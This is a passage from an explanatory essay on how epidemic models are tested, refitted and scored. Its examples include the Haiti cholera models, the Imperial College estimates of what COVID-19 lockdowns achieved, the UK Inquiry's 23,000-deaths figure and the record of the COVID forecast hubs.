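Here β0 is the normal transmission rate, D is daily deaths per million people and k measures how strongly people react. Suppose infections peaked when D was 5. Almost everyone was still susceptible, so 2.5/(1 + 5k) must equal 1, which gives k = 0.3. Matching the peak is no evidence for this version either, because the modeller used the peak to choose k.

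But this version also predicts that, if people reacted by cutting contacts, contacts at the peak were 40 per cent of normal. It predicts that infections will start to grow again when deaths drop below five per million, as long as most people are still susceptible. If the epidemic faded away while contacts returned to normal, the revised model would be wrong.

Popper's condition favours the second repair, but it doesn't settle when a modeller should repair a failed model and when to abandon it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos addressed this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his answer as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In a talk summarised in LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos argued that every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples", so a single failure isn't enough to reject it. A good theory also predicts new and surprising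 facts, as Newton's did with the return of Halley's comet. On this view, a repair is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only protects the theory from the latest failure, as letting β fall as required does. The version based on deaths makes new predictions, but it is progressive only if some of them are confirmed.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo also asks whether the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) says that a claim has not passed a severe test if little has been done to refute it. Suppose infections peaked because of warm summer weather, while people behaved normally. The behaviour model would still have matched the peak with k at 0.3, so the match was not a severe test. A survey of contacts would be a much more severe test, because it would find contacts near 100 per cent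 of normal instead of 40 per cent.

Lakatos and Mayo can disagree about the same result. If a model predicted that infections would rise again in the autumn and they did, Lakatos could count this as a successful new prediction. Mayo would consider it weak evidence for the model, because colder weather could also have caused the rise.

The number of repairs a modeller tries matters too. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) warns that data dredging and cherry-picking often lead researchers to report effects that aren't real. A modeller might try terms for behaviour, weather, immunity and changes in testing, then publish only the one that fits best. One of them would probably fit well even if all four were wrong.

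Hossain and Alam show that a wrong change to a model can still improve its fit. They generated an epidemic from the ordinary SIR model, which has no memory, and halved transmission around day 40. They then fitted the memory model with a constant β. The best fit had an order of 0.80, and the expected evidence against an order of one (no memory) was about 900 on the scale used in the table. A modeller could easily have taken this as strong evidence of memory, when the cause was the change in transmission.

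### Transmission rates as measurements

Modellers who use a varying β(t) can reply that they are measuring transmission, not explaining it. A thermometer can show any temperature, and this is not a fault as long as its readings are right.

Simulations can check whether a method recovers the true transmission rate, because that rate is known. *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models* describes a simulated epidemic whose transmission rate rose and fell in a regular wave. The method recovered both the wave and the reproduction number accurately. However, the fitted model had the same structure as the one that generated the data, and the team knew how the simulated cases were reported. In a real epidemic, a change in testing can look like a change in transmission.

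Independent information about what drives transmission is a better check. Pollicott and colleagues recovered β(t) from British measles cases between 1948 and 1956 without using any information about schools. Transmission was lowest during the summer school holidays and highest in the first month after the summer or winter break. It also had a cycle that repeated three times a year, matching the Christmas, Easter and summer breaks. The yearly and three-times-a-year cycles appeared for a wide range of starting values, and remained when the team nearly doubled the case numbers to allow for unreported infections.

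Other features were less certain. The team could not reliably tell from the data whether the peaks in transmission grew over the years, because the answer depended on the starting value of β. They also had not predicted the link between the shorter cycle and the three school breaks, which an anonymous referee pointed out to them. But other researchers had long suspected that school contacts drove measles, and an unrelated error would be unlikely to follow the school calendar.

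Modellers can make a model easier to test by requiring β(t) to change smoothly, follow a simple formula or depend on a measured quantity such as rainfall. But a wrong restriction causes its own errors. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) warns that a fixed formula for β(t) can bias a model when nobody knows how transmission changed. Requiring smoothness can also blur a sudden change, so *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* checks whether it could have distorted the estimated timing of infections.

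Fitting several kinds of data at once helps only if the modeller does not let another parameter vary for each. *Epidemiological Forecasting with Model Reduction of Compartmental Models* fits an SIR model to the numbers of both infected and removed people, but lets both β and γ vary over time. The removed series determines γ(t), and the infected series determines β(t). The model could therefore fit almost any pair of series exactly, provided that the number of removed people never falls and new infections are never negative. The paper recommends the model partly for its "optimal fitting" properties, but an excellent fit is almost guaranteed with this much freedom.

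### What refining a model requires

Modellers often say that they have refined a model after a failed prediction. To do more than restore the fit, the new version has to rule out something that could plausibly happen. The modeller should limit the number of new parameters, connect them to something measurable and compare the revision with other explanations for the failure. The revised model then has to predict data not used in the revision.

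Four teams modelled the cholera outbreak that began in Haiti in 2010, and agreed that only an extensive nationwide vaccination campaign would eliminate the disease. There was no such campaign, yet Haiti had no confirmed cases from February 2019 to September 2022. In *Informing policy via dynamic models*, Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues (2023) refitted three of the four models to the original data.

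Wheeler's team began with a benchmark, a simple statistical model that predicts each week's cases from the previous week's. Simulations from the three original models had looked like the real outbreak, but all three models had a worse AIC than the benchmark. After refitting, two of them beat it. The team also reviewed 32 papers that had used mechanistic models of the Haitian outbreak, and none had made this kind of comparison.

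The benchmark also helped the team locate errors. One model failed to reproduce the increase in cases after Hurricane Matthew in October 2016, so they added a hurricane effect for the two worst-fitting areas. They also added a single parameter to a national model to let transmission rise or fall steadily over the years. The estimated fall was 7.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 to 17.9. Unlike a free β(t), this parameter could have come out at zero, which would have meant that the data did not support the change. The team did not formally test whether health workers had simply reported fewer cases, but cited evidence that reporting had stayed the same or improved.

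The national model also included a seasonal pattern of transmission. The team estimated this pattern from cases alone, and it closely resembled the pattern of rainfall in Haiti. Earlier studies had already linked cholera to rain, so this was unsurprising, but a badly wrong model could easily have produced a different pattern.

Another estimate put the duration of immunity after infection in one model at 140 billion years, about ten times the age of the universe. Wheeler and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was compensating for something it left out, such as local vaccination and other control measures, not as evidence that immunity is permanent. This model also still did worse than its benchmark.

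Much of the improvement came from how the models were fitted and run, not from changes to their biology. The national model fitted better mainly because the team spent more computing time searching for the best parameter values. The original forecasts had also started from the beginning of the outbreak instead of from the latest data, which partly explains why they failed to predict that cholera would disappear. If a modeller had responded to the failure by adding a flexible behaviour term, it might have corrected the forecasts and led the modeller to mistake fitting errors for an effect of behaviour.

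The refitted models gave cholera a moderate chance of disappearing, which is closer to what happened. But the team acknowledge that they knew the outcome when they changed the models, and they say that other models might fit well yet predict poorly. For a severe test, they would have to stop changing the models and then compare their forecasts with new data.

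## Using fitted models to measure what lockdowns did

A forecast of cholera in Haiti could be checked against later cases. An estimate of what a policy achieved is harder to check, because nobody can observe the same epidemic without the policy. The best-known estimate of this kind came from Imperial College London, whose projections had helped persuade the British government to lock down. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, published in *Nature* in June 2020, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues calculated that lockdowns and other measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by 4 May.

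According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had opened the paper 250,000 times by June, and the Belgian state used it in legal proceedings to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

### From deaths to infections

Testing missed most infections in the spring of 2020, so the team worked backwards from deaths. Their model has two main equations. The first gives new infections on day t:

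c(t) = Rt × [g(1)c(t − 1) + g(2)c(t − 2) + …]

Here g(s) is the share of a person's onward transmission that happens s days after infection. A small correction lowers the result as people become immune. The second equation turns infections into deaths:

d(t) = IFR × [π(1)c(t − 1) + π(2)c(t − 2) + …]

The infection fatality rate (IFR) is the share of infections that end in death, and π(s) is the share of those deaths that occur s days after infection. The team took g, π and the IFR from earlier studies, so changes in Rt had to account for the rise and fall in deaths.

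In the model, Rt could change only on days when a government introduced one of five measures: isolation of people with symptoms, encouragement to keep a distance, school closures, a ban on public events, and lockdown. Each measure multiplied Rt by a fixed factor. If R0 was 3.8, for example, and school closures cut transmission by 10 per cent and lockdown by 80 per cent, Rt would end at 3.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.68. The factors were the same in all 11 countries, except that the last measure in each country, usually lockdown, could work better or worse there than elsewhere. Data from countries with older epidemics, such as Italy, therefore helped to estimate the effects in countries with newer ones.

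The fitted Rt fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of 82 per cent, and was below one in every country by 4 May. Between 12 and 15 million people had been infected, or 3.2 to 4.0 per cent of the population. Lockdown alone cut Rt by 81 per cent (95 per cent interval 75 to 87). On these averages, the other four measures together lowered it by only about a tenth. Flaxman and colleagues said they could not separate the effects of those four because governments had introduced them so close together.

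The model made good predictions of deaths for 14 days that the team had left out of the fit, and its estimates of total infections agreed with early antibody surveys, including a large one in Spain. These checks support the estimates of how many people had caught the virus and of whether Rt was below one, but they provide little evidence about what had lowered Rt, or on which day.

### How the 3.1 million was calculated

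The team estimated the deaths averted by running the model again with the reproduction number held at its starting level, then subtracting the deaths in the fitted version. The final-size equation gives almost the same answer. With an R0 of 3.8, about 97 per cent of the 375 million people in the 11 countries would catch the virus. The team's figures imply that about one infection in 100 was fatal, so some 3.6 million people would die, most of them by early May.

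The estimate of 3.1 million lives saved therefore depends mainly on R0, the fatality rate and the assumption that nobody would have changed their behaviour unless told to. It depends very little on how well the measures worked. About 129,000 people had died by 4 May, and if twice as many had died, the estimate would still have been about 3 million.

Flaxman and colleagues called this counterfactual "illustrative only" and expected that Rt would have fallen somewhat without government action. They also noted that the model ignored the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, an error in the opposite direction. They still considered the estimate plausible.

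The estimate of lives saved also depends on the assumption that everyone is equally susceptible. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a review that argues against lockdowns, cites a version of the model in which people differ in susceptibility or contacts. This version fitted the deaths better, predicted the next 14 days more accurately and gave an estimate of 132,400 lives saved. But that implies only about 260,000 deaths in all 11 countries without measures, and Britain alone later recorded roughly 200,000 despite restrictions and vaccines. New variants and fading immunity account for some of those later deaths, but the low estimate has the same weakness as the very low herd immunity thresholds of 2020, because deaths from a single wave cannot show how much of the decline came from immunity and how much from caution.

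### Why lockdown got the credit

In almost every country, deaths rose, the government imposed a lockdown, and deaths then fell. Wood and colleagues argue that this pattern was inevitable and so can't show whether lockdowns caused the fall. Lockdown is a last resort, so governments impose it after their other measures and only while cases or deaths are still rising. Every wave ends eventually, so the fall has to come afterwards. Deaths also lag weeks behind infections, so rising deaths just before lockdown do not show that the earlier measures had failed.

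The model's design also favoured finding a large effect for lockdown. When five measures start within days of one another, their separate effects cannot be estimated from deaths alone, so the results depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions. The Edinburgh statistician Simon Wood points out in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* that the prior used in the *Nature* paper favoured a few large changes in Rt over several small ones.

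In Sweden, Rt fell below one without a lockdown. The model could still fit the Swedish deaths because it adjusted the effect of the last measure separately for each country, and Sweden's last measure was a ban on public events. The model therefore attributed a large effect to the ban in Sweden, although such bans seemed to achieve little in the other ten countries. Without the adjustment, the fall in Swedish transmission could have gone unexplained and counted against the idea that only lockdown worked.

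In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) reran the original code and found that small, plausible changes to how the measures were defined could greatly change their estimated effects. They accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus, but saw no clear basis for claiming that the data identified the effect of lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues had reported that lockdown still had a large effect in every country when they estimated it separately for each. This answers the complaint about sharing effects between countries, but those fits still allowed Rt to change only when a government acted.

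In 2021 Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues dropped that rule by using a second Imperial model, built for the United States, in which Rt followed data on people's movements. When they applied it to Europe, Rt was typically already low when lockdowns began, so they estimated little or no benefit from lockdown. The second model also fitted the data better. Movement data are an imperfect guide to transmission because they don't record whether people wash their hands or meet outdoors. But two models from the same group could lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

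Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) made a less convincing objection in a commentary on the original paper, arguing that Rt falls automatically as people become immune. But with 4 per cent of people infected, immunity lowers Rt by 4 per cent in a standard model and by about 11 per cent with the variation between people that Gomes's group estimated for England and Scotland, both far less than 82 per cent.

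### Were infections already falling?

Wood examined what the deaths imply if a model makes no assumption about when policies took effect. This is difficult because the time from infection to death varies widely. In the distribution that Wood and colleagues later used, based on more than 24,000 fatal cases, half of the deaths come between 17 and 32 days after infection. Deaths from a single day's infections are therefore spread over weeks, and in the death data a sudden stop in transmission looks much like a gradual decline.

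Many infection curves could produce the same deaths, so Wood looked for a smooth one. In this reconstruction, fatal infections in Britain peaked several days before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden they peaked only a day or two later than in Britain. Wood then refitted the Imperial model to English hospital deaths, letting Rt vary smoothly instead of jumping on policy dates. In the refitted model, Rt fell below one before lockdown. At least for Britain, the timing in the *Nature* paper had come from assuming that Rt changed only on policy dates.

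The method also assumes smoothness, which could make it date a sharp peak too early. To test this, Wood simulated an epidemic that doubled every three days until lockdown, dropped at once to a fifth of its peak and then shrank by 5 per cent a day. The method put the peak one or two days too early, so Wood loosened the smoothness assumption around lockdown until the method dated the simulated peak correctly. With this change, a peak on the eve of lockdown was still very unlikely given the real data, and the most likely date moved by only one day.

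In the REACT-2 survey, people in England with antibodies reported when their symptoms had started. Their answers, which did not depend on death data, put the peak in infections slightly earlier still. Some of them had probably mistaken an ordinary cold in February or early March for COVID-19, but Wood and colleagues argue that such mistakes were too few to explain the drop in infections before lockdown.

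Other British teams disagreed. In a paper that later became central to the public inquiry, Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial fitted a much more detailed model to deaths, hospital occupancy, virus tests and antibody surveys from seven English regions. They found that infections rose until the eve of lockdown, and concluded that only national lockdown had consistently brought Rt below one. Their model let the trend in the transmission rate change at 12 dates, which they chose to match government decisions. Wood and Ernst Wit replaced this with a smooth curve and reset several biological rates to the values in the studies that Knock's team had cited. They again found that infections fell before lockdown. Because they also changed the biological rates, it is harder to tell how much of the difference came from the smooth curve.

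Wood's argument for a flexible Rt does not depend on which side is right about the peak. Suppose that at the start of lockdown 90 of every 100 infected people are at home, where each infects 0.5 others, and 10 are key workers, who each infect one. The overall Rt is 0.55. If the groups don't infect each other, four generations later there are fewer than 6 infected people at home for every 10 infected key workers, and Rt has risen to 0.82, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The *Nature* model held Rt constant throughout lockdown, so it could not represent this rise.

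Wood and colleagues applied the same method to ten European countries and found that infections usually began to fall before lockdown or without one. The first Belgian and second Italian lockdowns were the exceptions. But before the first lockdowns, Rt was clearly below one only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. In most other cases it was close to one, so the measures already in place may have been only just enough to reduce infections.

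Wood does not claim to have proved that the British peak came before lockdown. Patients who caught the virus in hospital probably died sooner than others, which could bias the dates, and improvements in treatment could shift the peak by up to a day. Even if the peak came first, lockdown could still have had an effect. In the reconstruction, Rt falls further after 24 March, and waves in Sweden and Switzerland lasted longer when those countries did not lock down.

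### What counts as the effect of a lockdown

People may cut their contacts because they read about Italian hospitals, because the government advises it, or because they expect an order within days. If a model lets Rt change only on policy dates, the effect of these cuts is counted as an effect of the nearest measure. Streicher and colleagues report that the Imperial team estimated a much smaller lockdown effect in a new evaluation a year after the first, and attributed the difference to people changing their behaviour in anticipation.

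Another problem is that "lockdown" in the *Nature* paper covers almost everything that happened when a country shut down. Jan Brauner and colleagues used data from 41 countries to estimate the effects of separate measures. They found that closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing businesses each reduced transmission considerably, while ordering people to stay at home added comparatively little. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because much of the effect that Brauner's team credited to closures is counted under lockdown in Flaxman's paper. But a government deciding whether to add a stay-at-home order needs Brauner's smaller estimate of what that order adds.

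The follow-up, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, tested its estimates more thoroughly than most studies. It repeated the analysis of Europe's second wave under 86 sets of conditions, changing the model's structure, the assumed delays and the regions included, and testing for unrecorded influences. It estimated that night-time curfews cut transmission by 13 per cent, with an interval from 6 to 20. The paper argues that estimates which change greatly under such tests should not guide policy. Stability is only a partial safeguard, though, because every version of the analysis could share the same mistake about voluntary behaviour.

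Using data from more countries helps to separate the effects of measures that started together in one country. Poland, for example, introduced debt relief and contact tracing at almost the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using Polish data alone. Wilk, Łakomiec and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of government policies on the COVID-19 pandemic unraveled by mathematical modelling*, fitted models of 13 policies to data from 42 European countries. Separate models for each country overfitted badly, while a model with shared policy effects predicted the next two months better. Even so, its typical error was about 1.7 times the average daily number of infections. In the fitted model, information campaigns and income support were among the most effective policies, but stay-at-home orders were not. Income support may have helped people to stay at home, but it may also have coincided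 with other things that cautious governments did.

### Comparisons between places

Other researchers avoid transmission models and compare places with different policies. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data. The methods without a comparison group tended to give larger estimates of the effect, because people were changing their behaviour at the same time as governments acted. Comparing places with and without an order can subtract the changes common to both.

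For Sweden, several teams used the synthetic control method, which compares the country with an average of other countries, weighted to resemble Sweden before the others locked down. The later gap between Sweden and the average is the estimated effect. *The lockdown effect* found that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish deaths in the first half of 2020 by about 38 per cent, even though Swedes had greatly reduced their movements voluntarily. In *The unseen toll*, Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023) estimated that as many as 4,411 of the 46,554 deaths from all causes up to the end of September were avoidable. That would be around three-quarters of the number who died of COVID-19 in the first wave.

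Both results suggest that a mandatory lockdown would have saved lives in Sweden, but they differ by a factor of about two. The weights are fitted to a few weeks of early data, so a close match may be partly accidental. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* therefore advises researchers to trust such a result only when several indicators, such as infections and deaths, agree.

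According to Wood and colleagues, Imperial had also projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden under social distancing without lockdown, the scenario closest to Swedish policy. Fewer than 6,000 people died. A lockdown might still have saved many of them, but an estimate of its benefit based on the projection would have been several times too high.

Averaging across studies does not settle how much lockdowns did. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical public health interventions against COVID-19* combined five studies and found that lockdown reduced the daily growth in cases by 4.3 per cent. Almost none of the variation between the estimates was due to chance, so the studies were measuring different things or using incompatible methods. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* gives some of the reasons: governments respond to rising cases, combine measures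 differently and cannot assign lockdowns at random.

The Royal Society's 2023 review of the evidence nevertheless concluded that strict packages of measures had reduced transmission, and that distancing and lockdowns were the most effective group of measures. Most of the evidence was observational. The review supports the view, which Wood also accepts, that large reductions in contact slow the virus. It is much less useful for judging how much a legal order added to what people were already doing.

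Another way to build a counterfactual is to apply one country's pattern of transmission to another. In 2021 Swapnil Mishra and colleagues at Imperial estimated Rt in Britain, Sweden and Denmark without tying it to policy dates, then simulated each country's epidemic with the others' patterns. In these simulations, British deaths roughly doubled with the Swedish pattern, and Swedish deaths more than halved with the British or Danish one. This method avoids the unrealistic assumption that nobody reacts to an epidemic. But it attributes differences in transmission between countries to policy, when household size, travel and habits also affect transmission.

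### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core decision-making and political governance* gave new prominence to one of these estimates. Its executive summary said modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

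The percentage came from the paper by Knock and colleagues and from evidence by Neil Ferguson, who worked on both Imperial models. In the published paper, Knock and colleagues estimated that an earlier lockdown could have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent interval of 15,900 to 38,400 for the second figure. Even if the model was right, an earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

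Critics attacked the figure at once. In UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton called it "simply not credible", citing Wood's work and a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. That average is not directly comparable with the figure, because it does not measure the effect of acting a week sooner in a fast-growing epidemic. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports further objections from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford, who said that the estimate rested on untestable assumptions and mixed legal restrictions with voluntary changes. They also said that it did not come from a peer-reviewed study in a journal, but the Knock paper is one.

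The estimate did mix the effects of the lockdown and the voluntary measures, because the model moved both a week earlier. Ferguson confirmed this to the Office for Statistics Regulation, as Knock's paper had not made it explicit. In February 2026 the regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* told the Inquiry that its summary had overstated the certainty of the estimate and risked misdescribing it.

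| | Voluntary measures | Mandatory lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| What the summary seemed to describe | 16 March | 16 March |
| What the model simulated | 9 March | 16 March |

Starting the whole response a week earlier removes a week of early growth. If infections were doubling every seven days, this would halve the first wave, which is close to the Inquiry's figure. If they were doubling every three and a half days, it would cut the wave by three-quarters. Both results hold even if infections stopped rising before 23 March. An earlier response could therefore have saved tens of thousands of lives even if Wood's reconstruction is entirely correct, but much of the benefit might then have come from the voluntary measures.

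In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report said an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. Connah added that the finding rested on all the evidence, not one model, and that the clarification about voluntary measures "does not change the position". But the clarification does change what the 23,000 figure can support, because the model never simulated an earlier legal order on its own. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the Inquiry itself concluded that Britain might have avoided lockdown altogether if voluntary steps had begun before 16 March.

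## How forecasts have scored when checked

A forecast of next week's deaths, unlike an estimate of a lockdown's effect, can be checked soon afterwards, when health departments publish the count. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers set up forecast hubs, which collected forecasts from many teams every week in a common format. The hubs collected them before anyone knew the outcomes, so a team could not quietly drop a forecast that turned out badly.

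### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is the absolute error, the gap between the central forecast and the outcome. If a model forecasts 120 deaths and 150 people die, the absolute error is 30. This score ignores the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, accounts for that uncertainty, but a forecaster can achieve good coverage with intervals too wide to be useful.

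Most hubs therefore use the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines accuracy and uncertainty in one number. Lower scores are better. For a forecast with K prediction intervals,

WIS = (½|y − m| + P₁ + … + P_K) / (K + ½),

where y is the outcome and m the median forecast. Each interval, running from l to u, adds a penalty:

P = (α/2)(u − l) + the distance from y to the interval, if y lies outside it.

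Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, such as 0.05 for a 95 per cent interval. The penalty grows with the interval's width and with how far the outcome falls outside it. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, used 11 intervals. In the invented example below, which uses two, 110 people died last week.

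| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 122 die | WIS if 150 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 120 | 115–125 | 110–130 | 1.6 | 25.2 |
| Wide | 120 | 100–140 | 60–180 | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| No change | 110 | 95–125 | 60–160 | 6.4 | 22.0 |

If 150 people die, half the narrow forecast's absolute error is 15. Its 50 per cent interval adds 2.5 for width and 25 for missing the outcome, and its 95 per cent interval adds 0.5 and 20. The total is 63, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 25.2. The narrow forecast scores worse than "no change", even though its median was closer to the outcome, because its intervals were far too narrow.

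The usual baseline forecast assumes no change. Its median is the latest count, and its intervals reflect past week-to-week changes. The American hub divided each model's weighted interval score (WIS) by the baseline's, after adjusting for how difficult the model's forecasts were. The resulting relative WIS is below one if the model did better than the baseline on average, and above one if it did worse.

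### The American record

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the hub's forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, up to October 2021, and 28 models, including a baseline and an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts.

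Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The ensemble did best, with a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.61, or 39 per cent less error than the baseline. Its 95 per cent intervals contained 90 per cent of outcomes. Most other models were more overconfident, and the 95 per cent intervals of three of them contained only about a third of outcomes. IHME's transmission model, the successor to its early fitted curve, also beat the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.79, but its 95 per cent intervals contained only 59 per cent of outcomes.

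These averages include many quiet weeks. The models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes.

Forecasts of cases did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for the states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts beat the baseline, which does not match these numbers. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of 95 per cent intervals that contained the actual number of cases fell below 50 per cent. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the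 last set it posted, the number of cases in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95 per cent interval at every horizon.

The baseline always predicted no change, but it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals, which also give it an advantage over the narrow forecast in the example.

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, calculated the average percentage error of case forecasts four weeks ahead. About two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, and about a third did worse than a straight line through recent counts. The models covered different periods, so their errors are not directly comparable. The model with the lowest error, 5 per cent, made forecasts only for a short period in which cases never changed direction. Percentage errors also treat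 high and low forecasts unequally, because a forecast can be 500 per cent too high but never more than 100 per cent too low. Even so, the share of models that did worse than "no change" is about the same as in the state results of Lopez and colleagues, who used a better score and adjusted for missing forecasts.

The number of models that beat a baseline also depends on how steady the epidemic is. In the first of the four waves that Chharia and colleagues studied, the "no change" forecast had an average error of 31 per cent, and only four models beat both simple forecasts. In the third wave its average error was 74 per cent, and 32 models beat both. More teams were taking part by then, but the larger error also made "no change" much easier to beat.

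### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Most people who die of COVID-19 catch it weeks earlier, and many test positive before they die, so reported cases give advance warning of deaths. Of the 28 American death models, 24 used case data. Case forecasters have no equally reliable early signal. Lopez and colleagues report that internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts only modestly, and that results from wastewater are mixed. Case counts also change when testing rules change, even if infections stay the same.

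Bracher and colleagues registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose a flattering scoring method afterwards. They gave any team that missed a week the worst score that another team received for that forecast, which removed the incentive to skip difficult weeks. The table compares the average weighted interval score (WIS) of the baseline and the ensemble for Germany over the next ten weeks.

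| | Cases, 1 week ahead | Cases, 2 weeks ahead | Deaths, 1 week ahead | Deaths, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12,998 | 25,543 | 263 | 510 |
| Ensemble | 8,094 | 25,017 | 135 | 216 |
| Improvement | 38% | 2% | 49% | 58% |

The contrast between death and case forecasts is partly due to the period studied. German deaths rose fairly steadily, so the baseline, which always predicts no change, forecast them poorly. Cases levelled off in November after the government introduced new restrictions and testing rules. Most models overshot, while the baseline happened to be right.

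Total cases in Germany were roughly flat in late November, but infections kept rising among the oldest people, who were most likely to die. Most models ignored age and forecast too few deaths in December.

By the time rising cases make more deaths predictable, many of the infections that will cause those deaths have already happened. A reliable forecast of cases would give governments more time to act, but modellers found cases the hardest to forecast.

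### Longer horizons and turning points

Errors grow quickly with the length of a forecast. In the American hub, forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than those one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times as large as at one week. The largest increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models had not allowed for another wave.

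Imperial College London also published weekly forecasts of deaths. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, checked the group's own forecasts for 81 countries from March to November 2020. The average error was 0.4 times the number of deaths one week ahead and 2.6 times four weeks ahead. A few very large errors inflate the four-week average, but in about a third of cases the four-week error was still at least as large as the number of deaths.

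Bhatia and colleagues describe the errors as small, but they had not set a standard for acceptable performance in advance. The stated uncertainty was more reliable than the central forecasts. Even four weeks ahead, the 50 per cent intervals contained 46 per cent of outcomes.

They also compared the one-week forecasts with a "no change" forecast, which used the average of the last ten days. Imperial's forecasts had the smaller error in about three-quarters of the weeks when deaths were clearly growing or clearly declining. But "no change" did better in 69 per cent of the weeks when the epidemic was only probably growing, and in 75 per cent of those when its direction was unclear.

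Long forecasts can look more accurate when they are scored on cumulative deaths. Friedman and colleagues found that models released in October 2020 had a median error of 26.9 per cent in cumulative deaths after 12 weeks, but most of those deaths had often happened before the forecast began. Suppose 100,000 people have died and another 20,000 die over the next 12 weeks. A model that forecasts 10,000 more deaths underestimates the new deaths by half but the cumulative total by only 8 per cent.

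Some very large errors come from early 2020, when modellers had few data. In *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for models that covered Sweden that year. They included twelve studies that passed a check for bias, and added four reports from the Swedish public health agency because the reports had influenced policy. For patients in intensive care in Stockholm, the average errors ranged from 14 to 931 per cent. The two most accurate results came from two versions of the same model, calibrated with data up to the peak or later. The four forecasts made before the peak missed by between 224 and 931 per cent.

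Errors in the forecasts of deaths in Sweden ranged from 18 to 390 per cent. Gerlee and colleagues count four forecasts as acceptable overall, but two of these exceed the 20 per cent error limit given in their abstract. They could not check the case forecasts because Sweden's testing policy had changed too much during the year. Some of the modellers had meant to describe scenarios rather than make forecasts, but they often did not make this clear in their papers.

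Turning points remained difficult to predict even after modellers had more data and experience. American case forecasts predicted an increase most often when cases were in fact peaking. A follow-up study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead but struggled to predict the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant took over.

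### Why ensembles usually do better

Combining forecasts in an ensemble helps because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose two models forecast 80 and 130 deaths, and 100 people die. The forecasts miss by 20 and 30, but their average, 105, misses by only 5. If the forecasts were 120 and 130 instead, their average would miss by 25, which is the average of the two misses. An average can have a larger error than the best model, but never larger than the average error of its members. Many hubs use the median instead, because one extreme forecast hardly affects it.

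In the American results, Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet ranked in the top half more than 75 per cent of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. A health department cannot know which model will be best next week, so a model that is consistently good is more useful to it than one that is occasionally the best.

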